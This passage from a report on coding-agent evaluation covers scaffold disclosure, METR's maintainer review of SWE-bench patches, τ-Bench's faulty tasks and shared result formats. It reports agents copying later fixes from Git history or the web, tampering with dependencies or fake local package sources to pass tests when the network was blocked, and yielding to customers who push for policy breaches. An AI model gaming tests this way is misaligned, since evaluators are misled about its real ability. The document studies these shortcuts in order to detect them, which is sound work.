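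Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* is a good example of a detailed public description. It lists the tools, the token limits, the 484 tasks used and the reasons for leaving out the other 16, and the full prompt is in its log viewer. It also has a version number and a list of changes. In February 2026, Epoch AI released version 2.0.0, re-evaluated key models and found that their scores had risen significantly. Readers can tell from the version number that they shouldn't compare the new scores with the old ones. But Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, the environments and the token limits together, so even with this careful record, readers can't tell which change raised the scores.

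### The case for mandatory disclosure

Zhang and colleagues argue that scores on long tasks are not a valid way to compare models unless the evaluator discloses the scaffold. Their proposed disclosure, the Harness Card, has seven headings: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. Under "context", for example, an evaluator would state the maximum length of the conversation, how the scaffold shortens or retrieves old material, and whether it keeps memory between sessions. The card does not require evaluators to use the same scaffold.

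They also make a bolder claim, that for long tasks and models of similar ability, the scaffold is "often a stronger determinant of agent performance than the model it wraps". Some of their evidence comes from companies with products to sell. Of the eight scaffold changes in their main table, two come from Morph, which makes the search tool added in one of them. Two more come from LangChain and Vercel, which both sell tools for building agents. Another row gives a final score of 76.4% but no starting score, so it doesn't measure a change. The vendors' figures may well be right, but companies have little reason to publish changes that didn't help.

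Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment, which is better evidence. They tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one scaffold moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. The average variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the average variance between models.

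The study's design made that result more likely. Zhang and colleagues chose models with nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard and built the scaffolds to differ. The strongest scaffold had retries, checks and a way to shorten a long conversation, and the weakest had none of these. The researchers also report that the ranking of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons, but three of those reversals depend on a lead of half a point, or one attempt in 200. No model's two runs in a scaffold differed by more than one point. That is surprisingly steady, since Liu and Han cite ten reruns of one setup on the full benchmark whose scores spread by 2.2 to 6 points.

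The ratio of 7.8 also leaves out something important. As *MedicalHarness* (2026) points out, each of the two averages includes the interaction:

$$\overline{V}_{\text{scaffold}} = V_S + V_{MS} \qquad\qquad \overline{V}_{\text{model}} = V_M + V_{MS}$$

Here $V_S$, $V_M$ and $V_{MS}$ are the variances due to the scaffold, the model and the interaction. Only $V_S$ and $V_M$ therefore determine which average is larger. For the two Opus models, both averages are 9 + 25 = 34, so the ratio is 1. A reader who saw only that ratio would conclude that model and scaffold matter equally, and would miss the interaction, which is larger than either. In Zhang and colleagues' grid, the scaffold alone accounts for about 88% of the variation and most of the rest is interaction.

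Zhang and colleagues say their claim would be false if an experiment on long tasks with comparable models found more variance between models than between scaffolds. Liu and Han's results allow a rough test. The first four models in their table of hard tasks solved between 19 and 24 tasks on average. For these four, the average variance between models is 6.3, about twice the average variance between scaffolds, which is 2.8. But these models are less closely matched than Zhang and colleagues' three, and "comparable" has no agreed definition. Liu and Han also cite the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, where scores spanned 4.9 points across five scaffolds with one model and 16.8 points across twelve models with one scaffold.

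The scaffold can therefore affect a score more than the model does when the models are similar and the scaffolds are very different. The evidence doesn't show that scaffolds generally matter more than models for current coding agents. There is still a case for disclosing the scaffold, because a single pairing that gains 14 or 36 points is enough to mislead someone who doesn't know which scaffold produced the score.

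### What only crossed runs can show

With a disclosed scaffold, a reader can tell whether two scores come from the same setup and can try to reproduce either one. But disclosure alone doesn't explain why two scores differ. Snorkel AI's leaderboard for a coding benchmark lists the scaffold, its version and the reasoning effort in every row. GPT-6 Astra has a strict solve rate of 16.3% with Codex version 0.153.3 at extra-high effort, and 14.8% with version 0.159.2 at medium effort. Because both the version and the effort changed, readers can't tell from these rows which one caused the difference, or whether either did.

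Zhang and colleagues accept two designs for comparing models. In a locked design, the evaluator runs every model in the same scaffold. This gives a fair ranking for that scaffold, but the ranking might differ in another. In a crossed design, the evaluator runs at least two models in each of at least two scaffolds and holds everything else constant. Only crossed runs can measure the interaction between model and scaffold, because running a model in a single scaffold gives no information about how it would do in another.

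Many leaderboards test only some combinations of model and scaffold. Hardy and colleagues count 13 models, two scaffolds and 14 pairings in HAL's data for USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, so only one model ran in both scaffolds. Even complete records of those 14 runs would not show how the other 12 models respond to a change of scaffold.

Crossed runs can be affordable. The four Opus runs cost about $1,000 in total at HAL's listed prices, and Zhang and colleagues put the cost of their grid at $216. Repeating each run would roughly double the cost, but without repeats an evaluator can't separate the interaction from noise. To find out which part of a scaffold matters, an evaluator needs further runs that change one part at a time. Zhang and colleagues didn't do such runs, and their scaffolds differ in more than a dozen ways.

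The results also apply only to the scaffolds in the grid. Before anyone tried Claude Code, HAL had already run both Opus models in both CORE-Agent and its own general-purpose scaffold. On the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, the older model leads by four tasks in CORE-Agent and by one in the other scaffold. Those runs showed little sign of the interaction that later appeared with Claude Code.

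## SWE-bench Verified and τ-Bench: new conclusions from saved patches and transcripts

Outsiders can answer some questions from files the evaluator has already saved, though they would have to run the model to learn how it would do in an untried scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, the most important of these files is the patch, the model's proposed change to the code. The benchmark tests only whether the patch works, but the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions.

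In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, published a study of how often maintainers would accept patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. It took the patches from Epoch AI's published runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and didn't run any models itself.

### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR recruited two maintainers from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects restored to their state at the time of each bug. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave their main reason. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted, and didn't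 tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Of the 296 AI patches, 265 had passed the tests, or about 56% of the five models' attempts at the 95 tasks. The maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 34.9 points lower, at roughly 21%. Dividing by 0.68 raises the acceptance rate to about 31%. METR puts the adjusted gap at 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7, and concludes that even after the adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

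METR's standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%, so it understates the uncertainty in the size of the gap. The 68% comes from only 47 human patches, and the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. That would put the gap between about 18 and 30 points, so the gap is real even at the low end.

Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style and others because they broke other code or didn't properly fix the bug. GPT-5's patches had more style problems than those of the recent Anthropic models. A reader who only wants to know whether a model can fix the bug should therefore subtract less than 24 points from the automated score. METR also tried counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, but the adjusted scores were still about half the automated ones.

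The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn and 23 for Sphinx to 43 for pytest. Since pytest had a single reviewer, METR's data can't show whether the project has high standards or the reviewer was unusually strict.

METR doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after a review. Better prompts might also fix many of the style problems. The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the 24-point gap may not hold for current models. METR found that maintainer acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score. When METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

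METR's analysis is also limited by its assumption that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 tasks, and found one task on which the tests had rejected a valid fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports many more faults among the hardest tasks. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious problems in 59.4% of the tasks. In one, the tests import a function by a name that isn't in the bug report, so a correct fix that doesn't use that name fails. If maintainers would have accepted one in ten of the failing patches in METR's sample, the adjusted gap would shrink by six or seven points.

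METR needed only a small part of the record: the patches, the model and task behind each one, and the test results. It also needed to know that the models had not been asked to write tests, so that it could tell the maintainers not to penalise missing ones. It did not need the transcripts, token counts or access to the models. The scaffold matters more for generalising the result. METR used runs from before Epoch AI's February 2026 upgrade. It guesses that a better scaffold would change the automated and maintainer scores about equally, but it didn't test this.

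Saved patches can also be regraded with less effort by running new tests on them. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write additional tests for SWE-bench tasks. These tests exposed 169 patches on SWE-bench Verified that had wrongly passed, and the corrections affected 24.4% of the leaderboard's entries. This method can catch patches that don't fix the bug, but it can't detect unreadable code.

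### Models that looked up the answer

A patch doesn't show how the model arrived at it. In 2025, Kahn, Kreuk and others reported on GitHub that models could look up the answers to some SWE-bench tasks. The tasks come from projects that use Git, a program that stores every version of the code. The containers held the code from before the human fix and also later versions that included it, so a model with a command line could find the fix and copy it.

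The transcripts showed models doing this. In one, a model working on an old version of pytest found that a later version had fixed the same bug, and decided to apply that fix. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes a similar run on a Django task, in which the model displayed the later fix, edited the function accordingly and checked the result. A maintainer who reviewed only the patch might have thought the model had worked out the fix itself.

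The SWE-bench team removed the later history from its containers and said the flaw had affected a tiny fraction of runs and did not change the overall picture. That may have been right at the time, but the people who found the flaw had only searched the transcripts quickly and had no automatic way to check the rest.

In November 2025, SWE-bench (2025) published a different check that used only the patches. A script compared every leaderboard submission with the human fixes, ignoring comments and some formatting. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 6.7% of patches contained the human fix word for word, and no normal submission exceeded 13%. One outlier reached 78.7%, but its file contained 2,236 patches instead of 500, probably because someone had uploaded the wrong file. Only 3.2% of the relevant 500 matched.

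This check is good at finding wholesale copying, but it misses a model that reads the human fix and rewrites it slightly. An exact match also doesn't prove that the model looked up the fix, because two people can write the same short fix independently and a model may remember public code from its training. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 because of this and the faulty tests.

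Transcripts can show whether a model looked up information or remembered it, at least when they record the command used for the lookup. They are less reliable for detecting what a model remembered. In one case, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned a parameter that Django added in a later version, but a model could use the same knowledge without writing it down.

Outsiders found this problem in transcripts that the developer of IQuest-Coder-V1 published from its own evaluation. The developer had tested the model in outdated containers, and the model looked up later fixes. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, later counted 79 history lookups among 4,006 of the model's actions. That is only 2%, but a single lookup can be enough to solve a task.

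### Marking lookups as failures, or rerunning the test

*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes one way to handle the score of a model that has looked up answers. If a scaffold can't completely block the Git commands that allow this, the evaluators search each transcript afterwards and mark any successful run that contains one of those commands as a failure. Like other rescoring, this takes little compute. But programmers also read a project's earlier history for legitimate reasons, and a model that looked up a fix might have solved the task without it.

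Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool and its own models, studied SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that an AI auditor read Claude Opus 4.8's transcripts and judged that 63% of its successes relied on a retrieved fix, usually from the public web. If all of those counted as failures, the model's score would fall from 87.1% to about 32%. When Cursor reran the test with the history removed and internet access restricted, the model scored 73.0%. Even if the rerun successes included every task the model had failed the first time, it must also have solved at least half of the tasks with retrieved fixes by itself.

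*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. A frontier model had copied fixes word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of those tasks, or about two-thirds.

A transcript can therefore show that a model looked up an answer, but not whether it needed to. Finding that out requires running the model again. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a controlled test on SWE-Bench Pro that keeps the working files identical, removes only the later history, and compares the scores. If the model did not benefit from the history, its score should change by no more than it normally does between runs.

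*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) made this kind of comparison on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual, whose containers still included later history for projects in languages other than Python. None of the eight models scored higher after the cleanup. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. The 2-point drop is only six tasks, so chance could easily explain it.

Zhong and colleagues found the same flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which models rewrite code that has been removed from a project. After the maintainers fixed it, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. The scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, so it dropped from eight tasks to three. Four other models each lost two tasks, which is weaker evidence that they had benefited from the flaw. MiniMax-M2.5 also took nearly four times as long after the fix, as one would expect if it had been copying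 code instead of writing it.

Jain notes that SWE-bench had removed the later history from its official containers, but Cursor's copies were older. A useful record therefore needs to identify the container version as well as the benchmark. It also needs to identify the version of the setup that produced the patches. Epoch AI says that it now removes all history after the date of each bug report and blocks network access, but METR used patches from an earlier version of Epoch AI's setup. To find out whether any of those patches were copied, a reader would have to check the transcripts.

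Other evaluators have both repaired the benchmark and checked their own runs. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that a developer removed the later history, checked its models' runs for cheating with an AI judge and manual review, and found no significant amount. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* links to transcripts that show models exploiting the history and the network. The Center hid the history and blocked GitHub, but warns that stronger models may find other ways around the test.

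In real work, looking up a fix is often a perfectly good way to solve a bug, and often only the result matters. But an unsolved bug has no later fix to copy, so a score that depends on such fixes is a poor guide to how a model would handle one.

### Twenty-five faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline

Transcripts can also show that a score is too low. Kirgis and colleagues examined the 50 airline tasks in τ-Bench, a customer-service test. In each task, the agent talks to a customer played by a second language model, looks up bookings in a simulated database and makes changes, while following the airline's written policy. The grader compares the agent's actions with an expected set.

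The analysis covers 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers used runs from their own work on agent reliability, so they weren't outsiders reinterpreting somebody else's record. However, the scores they reinterpreted were for models and a benchmark that others had developed.

They report pass^5, the average chance that all five attempts at a task succeed. Suppose an agent tries four tasks five times each, and succeeds 5, 5, 4 and 0 times. It succeeds in 70% of its attempts (14 of 20), but its pass^5 is only 50% because it succeeds every time on just two of the four tasks. If the evaluator finds that the last task has a wrong answer key and removes the task, pass^5 rises to 67% (two of three), although the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

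With more than five attempts per task, Kirgis and colleagues estimate the figure from all of them:

$$\text{pass}^5 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \frac{\binom{c_i}{5}}{\binom{n_i}{5}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks, $n_i$ is the number of attempts at task $i$, and $c_i$ is the number that succeeded. The fraction is the share of possible five-attempt groups in which every attempt succeeded. For a task with eight successes in ten attempts, it is 56/252, or 22%.

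To find faulty tasks, Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which the more capable models did relatively badly. They then gave two AI judges the prompts, transcripts, submissions and expected answers, and asked whether the agent should have passed. Finally, they checked every task by hand.

They found that 25 of the 50 tasks were flawed. In nine, the expected actions conflicted with the airline's policy, for instance by including a prohibited cancellation. Eight had ambiguous instructions, such as a customer who doesn't want to "waste" a certificate but never defines waste. The other eight had database or grading errors. In one, the answer key gives a different date of birth from the one the agent can look up.

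Without these tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% (10.4 of 50 tasks) to 40.0% (10 of 25). Agents had therefore reliably passed an average of 0.4 of the 25 flawed tasks, and nearly all of the increase comes from dividing by 25 instead of 50.

Removing flawed tasks that were nearly impossible would have this effect, but so would removing valid tasks that were merely very difficult, and Kirgis and colleagues began their search with tasks that agents failed. The higher figure therefore depends on whether they judged each task correctly. After finishing, they learned that Cuadron and others at Amazon had already flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were also on the Kirgis list. Two random lists of those sizes would share about 12.

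The 40.0% is a score on the 25 sound tasks, not an estimate of how the agents would do if someone repaired the other 25. Kirgis and colleagues describe the original scores as under-elicited, but the original and revised scores come from the same agent runs, with the same prompts, tools and scaffold, and differ only in which tasks they count.

The AI judges would not have been good enough on their own. The table compares them with the manual review, using task counts calculated from the reported precision and recall.

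| | Tasks flagged | Also flagged by hand | Wrongly flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 9 | 1 |

An evaluator who trusted GPT-5 would have thrown out 12 tasks that the manual review found sound. The judges still worked well for producing a shortlist, because they missed very little. The manual review could also contain mistakes, and it disagrees with Amazon's list about nine tasks.

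The same transcripts also show how often a model gives in when a customer pushes for something the policy forbids, which no regrading would have revealed. The customer has instructions to do this in 13 of the 25 sound tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. That difference would matter to an airline choosing between them, although 13 tasks are too few to measure it precisely.

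### Which part of the log each finding needed

Kirgis and colleagues divide a log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts, including its instructions, tools and starting environment. The execution is the sequence of responses, tool calls, results and error messages. The outputs are the final submission and its grading.

| Finding | Inputs | Execution | Outputs |
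|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers would reject many passing patches | Bug report and original code | Not needed | Patches and test results |
| Models looked up later fixes | State of the container | Commands and their results | Test results, to see whether lookups coincided with successes |
| τ-Bench's expected actions broke the airline's policy | Policy and customer's instructions | Agent's actions | Expected actions and marks |
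| τ-Bench's database disagreed with its answer key | Customer's instructions | Results of database searches | Expected actions and marks |
| Customers talked agents into breaking the policy | Policy | Conversation and changes to bookings | Not needed |

Different findings required different parts of the log. The final submissions alone would have been enough for METR's study, but not for the discovery about Git. Without the airline's policy, readers of the conversations could not have told a justified refusal from a mistake.

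For this reason, Kirgis and colleagues recommend that evaluators decide what they want to find out before collecting or reading logs, and then check that the logs contain the information they need. An evaluator searching for an agent that deletes a database needs to avoid missing any cases, but can check the few suspicious ones by hand. Estimating how much a behaviour raises the score also requires limiting false alarms.

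They also recommend writing a precise rule for labelling transcripts and comparing the labels with human judgements on transcripts that weren't used to write the rule. The last step is to compare the labels with the results. If a model looked up fixes only in runs that it failed anyway, the lookups didn't inflate its score. If lookups were more common in successful runs, they may have inflated the score, but the association alone doesn't prove that they did. The model might also look up fixes more often on hard tasks, for example, which would hide part of the benefit.

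### Finding problems that nobody has described

AI judges may miss new kinds of cheating, which is a more serious weakness than false alarms. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which an agent used Git to retrieve a fix, it classified the action as routine. It identified the problem only after they gave it the report about the SWE-bench flaw. A judge like this can still help count a known kind of cheating.

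Zhong and colleagues built a tool, Hodoscope, to help people find new ones. It splits transcripts into individual actions, has a language model summarise each action without task details, and places similar summaries near each other on a map. It then highlights regions where one model's actions are much more common than other models'. A person reads a few actions from those regions and decides whether they are legitimate.

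In three tests covering more than 63,000 actions in total, a reviewer who followed the tool's suggestions reached the first confirmed problem within about four actions on average. Random sampling took 6 to 91 actions. Zhong and colleagues needed less than ten minutes of reading per discovery. Because the tool compares groups, it could miss a trick that all the models use equally often.

These results weaken the objection that reading logs costs too much. Kirgis and colleagues add that a judge reads a transcript only a few times, while an agent reprocesses its growing history at every step, so analysing a run can cost less than repeating it. Reading transcripts with millions of tokens is still expensive, and a small evaluator might reasonably prefer to spend the money on more tasks. Some evaluators also have reasons to keep transcripts confidential, which would prevent outsiders from reading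 them.

### Whether better benchmarks would be enough

Kirgis and colleagues argue that benchmark designers can't foresee every shortcut, especially on long tasks. This is their reply to the argument that evaluators should spend their time building better benchmarks. The SWE-bench case could be used to support that argument, because nobody would have needed to search the transcripts for lookups of later fixes if the containers had never included them.

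Experts had screened SWE-bench Verified for faulty tasks, but a later audit still found many. SWE-Bench Pro was supposed to improve on it, but its containers had the same Git flaw. When Dan and colleagues revised SWE-Bench Pro in 2026, they repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the review.

Part of that review relied on transcripts. Dan and colleagues ran two models in two scaffolds each, and an AI judge read the failed runs to decide whether the model or the task caused the failure. It flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that a separate comparison of the instructions, tests and human fixes had not flagged. In one, two agents followed the instructions and reported a name as "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". Engineers then checked all the flags from both audits and left 45 tasks unchanged because the reported problem was unfounded.

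Blocking the network also led some agents to another loophole. Unable to download a fix, they altered the local copies of other software that the project depends on, or set up a local source that supplied a fake version. The tests ran in the same container, so these changes could affect the result. The changes don't appear in the patch, so an outsider with only the saved patches and the original test results could not have discovered why those runs had passed. Dan and colleagues now apply each patch to a fresh copy of the project before testing it, which removes such changes.

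## Every Eval Ever and Evaluation Cards: a shared format and what it shows to be missing

Outsiders who want to combine saved results from several evaluators first have to make sense of each one's files. In February 2026 the EvalEval Coalition, a community of more than 500 people who work on AI evaluation, launched Every Eval Ever, a shared format with a public database. The coalition's Evaluation Cards website displays results from the database and flags missing or conflicting information. These two projects are the closest thing to provenance packaging that AI evaluators have, although they use their own terms instead of PROV's or RO-Crate's.

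### The logs of three evaluation harnesses

*Every Eval Ever* comes with converters for three widely used harnesses: Inspect, from the AI Security Institute, and the two that gave LLaMA 65B different scores on MMLU.

| Harness | What it writes | Where the individual answers are |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | One log with the task, dataset, model, software versions, settings, planned steps, start time and scores | In the same log, with a trace of each attempt |
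| HELM | A folder of four or five files, which separate the run's specification from its requests, marks and average scores | In the file of requests, with each prompt and output; the marks are in another file |
| lm-evaluation-harness | A results file with the settings for each task, the scores, the number of questions and the harness's version | In a separate file, if the evaluator turned on sample logging |

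The logs contain much of the same information, but in different places and forms. For example, lm-evaluation-harness records whether a higher score is better, while Every Eval Ever records whether a lower score is better.

Conversion can also introduce errors. When a saved answer from lm-evaluation-harness has no numerical score, the converter gives it a zero and labels it incorrect. When HELM's requests have no timestamps, the converter records the retrieval time as the evaluation time. A reader could catch the false zero because the converter also keeps the original metric values, but an empty field would be safer in both cases. The EvalEval Coalition follows a stricter rule on its website, where it never fills in a score that nobody published (*A reporting layer for AI evaluations*).

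### Five blocks, with few required fields

A record in Every Eval Ever describes one model's run in five blocks. The first states who produced the result, whether it comes from a log or from a document such as a paper, and whether the evaluator was the model's developer. The second identifies the model and the hosted service or inference engine that ran it. The third holds the generation settings, such as temperature and the limit on output tokens.

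The fourth block contains the scores and explains what they mean, including their range and any estimate of uncertainty. This matters even for a standard measure like perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. If $L$ is the model's total loss on the text and $N$ is the text's length, then

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L/N}$$

On the WikiText dataset, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 if $N$ counts tokens and 8.79 if it counts words, even though the loss is identical. Researchers who compress models often compare perplexities across papers, and someone who mixed up the two figures might conclude that compression had badly damaged the model.

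The last block is an optional file with one line per question. Each line contains the prompt, the reference answer, the model's output, the score, and how the software extracted the answer. For an agent, the line contains the whole conversation, including tool calls. Outsiders need this file to rescore the answers. The main record includes a checksum so they can tell whether the file has changed.

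Few of these fields are compulsory. An evaluator must identify the source, the model, the evaluation library and the score, but can leave out every generation setting and write "unknown" for the library. The designers deliberately required little because a stricter format would have excluded most existing results. They also keep conflicting scores without deciding which is right. Nobody may edit an accepted record, so a correction is added as a new record, and the old one remains and links to the new one.

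By May 2026 the database held about 230,000 results for 22,235 models, originally in 31 formats. The designers calculated how often each format's records included certain fields, then averaged the 31 rates.

| Field | Average share of records that have it |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the source | 96% |
| Number of samples behind the score | 30% |
| Hosted service | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
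| Limit on output tokens | 23% |

The figure for the hosted service is much worse when every result counts equally, with the service missing or "unknown" in about 99% of runs. One reason is that 71% of the runs come from alphaXiv, a website about research papers, and papers seldom name the service.

### The same record in PROV

Most of the format's fields have a natural counterpart in PROV:

| Every Eval Ever | Closest PROV term | Difficulty in translating it |
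|---|---|---|
| Model and dataset | Entities that the run used | The format assumes a single model |
| Library and settings | A plan, or attributes of the run | The writer has to choose between them |
| Source organisation | An agent | It may have collected the score without running the test |
| Evaluator's relationship to the developer | None | It needs a custom attribute |
| Scores and answers | Entities that the run generated | Grading and averaging are not separate activities |
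| Pointer from an old record to its correction | A revision | PROV's relation points the other way |

The main thing missing from Every Eval Ever is explicit links between steps. It can connect an answer to a run and to a particular score, but it does not represent running the model, marking the answers and averaging the marks as separate activities, each with its own software, date and people. That is a small loss if one team did everything on the same afternoon. It matters much more when someone else marks the answers again, as METR did with the patches from Epoch AI's runs. In simplified PROV, the essential statements would be:

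```
used(maintainers' review, Epoch AI's patches)
wasGeneratedBy(acceptance rate, maintainers' review)
wasAssociatedWith(maintainers' review, METR)
```

METR could submit its acceptance rate as a new record, but the format has no standard field for identifying the run that produced the patches. METR would have to identify the run in a free-form field that software can't reliably interpret. Using the format's pointer for corrections would be misleading, because Epoch AI's automated score was not a mistake.

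Users have found other gaps. The EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* from July 2026 lists 79 open comments on the format. One is about how to record a system that passes work between several models. This problem already arises with scaffolds like CORE-Agent, which may send images to a second model. According to another comment, an average over a whole suite looks exactly like a score on a single benchmark, so software has to infer which one it is reading.

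Contributors also disagreed about the field for the evaluator's relationship, which covers only the relationship to the model's developer. A company that tests a rival's model on its own benchmark therefore counts as a third party. The field is even harder to fill in for sites that collect other people's scores. In July, a proposal to infer the relationship from whoever originally produced the score was still open for one such site, LLM Stats.

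PROV would not have settled these questions, because it doesn't define "first-party" or "score". An evaluator could combine the strengths of both by keeping Every Eval Ever's definitions and adding PROV's links between steps.

### Three models rerun on fourteen HELM benchmarks

The designers tested the format by comparing HELM's official results with their own reruns of three small open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on fourteen benchmarks, with one prompt and one response per question. They converted both sets of results to the format and compared the scores on each question.

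To match the questions, they computed a hash, a kind of fingerprint, from each prompt and its first correct answer. This worked for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark. All three failures were on Entity-Matching, which asks whether two product listings describe the same product. The two sides used the same 1,000 identification numbers but had no questions in common. Anyone who had matched the questions by number would have compared answers to different questions without noticing.

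The cause was a change in pandas, a Python library for working with tables. HELM picks the questions at random with a fixed seed, so the same code should always pick the same ones. A newer version of pandas ordered the rows differently, so the same random positions contained different products. The designers confirmed this by preparing the questions again with the old and new software. Every Eval Ever records the version of the evaluation library but has no standard field for the version of pandas, so even a record with every field filled in might not explain the mismatch.

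On a test of reasoning in plain English, Pythia's official answers were all blank and scored zero, while the rerun had real answers and a low score. Every Eval Ever showed that the answers were blank but not why. HELM's more detailed files showed that the model had produced text, but each answer began with a line break. HELM's settings ended each answer at the first line break, so everything after it was deleted. The official run had apparently gone through the hosting company Together AI, which the designers had to work out from HELM's own files and code. The rerun used Hugging Face's software on a local machine.

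A third mismatch probably wasn't a fault at all. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the official and repeated marks agreed about 92% of the time for all three models. This benchmark uses a temperature of 1, so the answers vary by design. If a model has probability $p_i$ of getting question $i$ right, two independent runs agree on it with probability $p_i^2 + (1-p_i)^2$. Averaged over all questions, this equals

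$$\bar{p}^2 + (1-\bar{p})^2 + 2\,\text{Var}(p_i)$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average probability of success. If every question had a 4% chance of success, two runs would agree on 92% of them. They would also agree on 92% if 16% of the questions were coin tosses and the model always got the same result on the others. The observed agreement is therefore consistent with chance but doesn't prove that chance was the only cause.

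HELM's settings for WikiFact specified five answers per question, but its official files stored only one, and the "any of five" score always equaled the score for one. The reruns stored all five. A reader who relied on the recorded setting would have misunderstood the official score.

Some smaller differences remain unexplained, mostly for Pythia. The questions matched and the answers themselves had changed, but the designers couldn't tell whether the model file, numerical precision, tokenizer or serving software was responsible. They had public weights and could run everything themselves. Outsiders who found a similar difference in a closed model would have fewer ways to investigate it.

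### The four signals of Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines the database with model details from public catalogues and benchmark descriptions that a language model extracts from papers and dataset pages. To group results for the same model, the software has to recognise that "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" belong together. In random samples of 200 names, it correctly identified 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks.

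The website also identifies more exactly what each benchmark score refers to. For instance, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The site then computes four signals. The table gives their rules and the results of a June 2026 audit of 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

| Signal | Rule | Result of the audit |
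|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Flag a result if its temperature or output limit is missing. For agents, also require the harness, plan and limits. | 96.5% of 50,461 results flagged |
| Completeness | Calculate how much of a list of 28 fields is filled in for each benchmark | Median of 10.7% |
| Provenance | Show who reported the score, whether anyone else did, and which risks relate to the benchmark | 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark had one reporter |
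| Comparability | Flag scores that differ by more than 5% of the metric's range | 51.9% of 181 groups with several reporters flagged |

(A "result" in the first row is a combination of model, benchmark and metric.)

Reuel and colleagues warn that developers might present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, although the score measures only how complete the documentation is. A result can also pass the reproducibility check without being reproducible, because the check ignores hardware and random seeds.

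### What the audit's figures mean

The audit compared developers with outside evaluators on 180 model-benchmark pairs that both had reported. On average, the developers' records had 0.0% of the basic reproducibility fields filled in, compared with 16.6% for the outside evaluators' records. Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers report their own results less fully than outside evaluators do.

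That may be true, but the audit measures only what reached the database, which may not include everything developers published. A developer might give the temperature in an appendix to its technical report, and a program that copies only the table of scores would miss it. Results converted from a harness's log can include the settings automatically, which gives whoever submits logs an advantage in the audit. An average of exactly zero may therefore reflect how developers' results entered the database as much as what developers disclosed. To find out, someone would have to read the original documents for the 180 pairs.

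Some of the gap in the public record is real. *ReproEvalCard* (Pattnayak and Bhatia, 2026) examined 55 papers on systems built from language models and found that 75% lacked controls for randomness and 61% lacked intermediate execution traces. Pape and colleagues found that researchers who run open models often fail to name their inference engine.

The completeness figure also needs caution. A score of 10.7% means three of 28 fields were filled, and many of those 28 fields come from the automatically written benchmark descriptions. Only 211 of these descriptions had been matched to the site's benchmarks. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a matched description scored 93% and the others 11%. The low median thus mainly shows that most benchmarks had no matched description, and the benchmarks' creators may have documented them well elsewhere.

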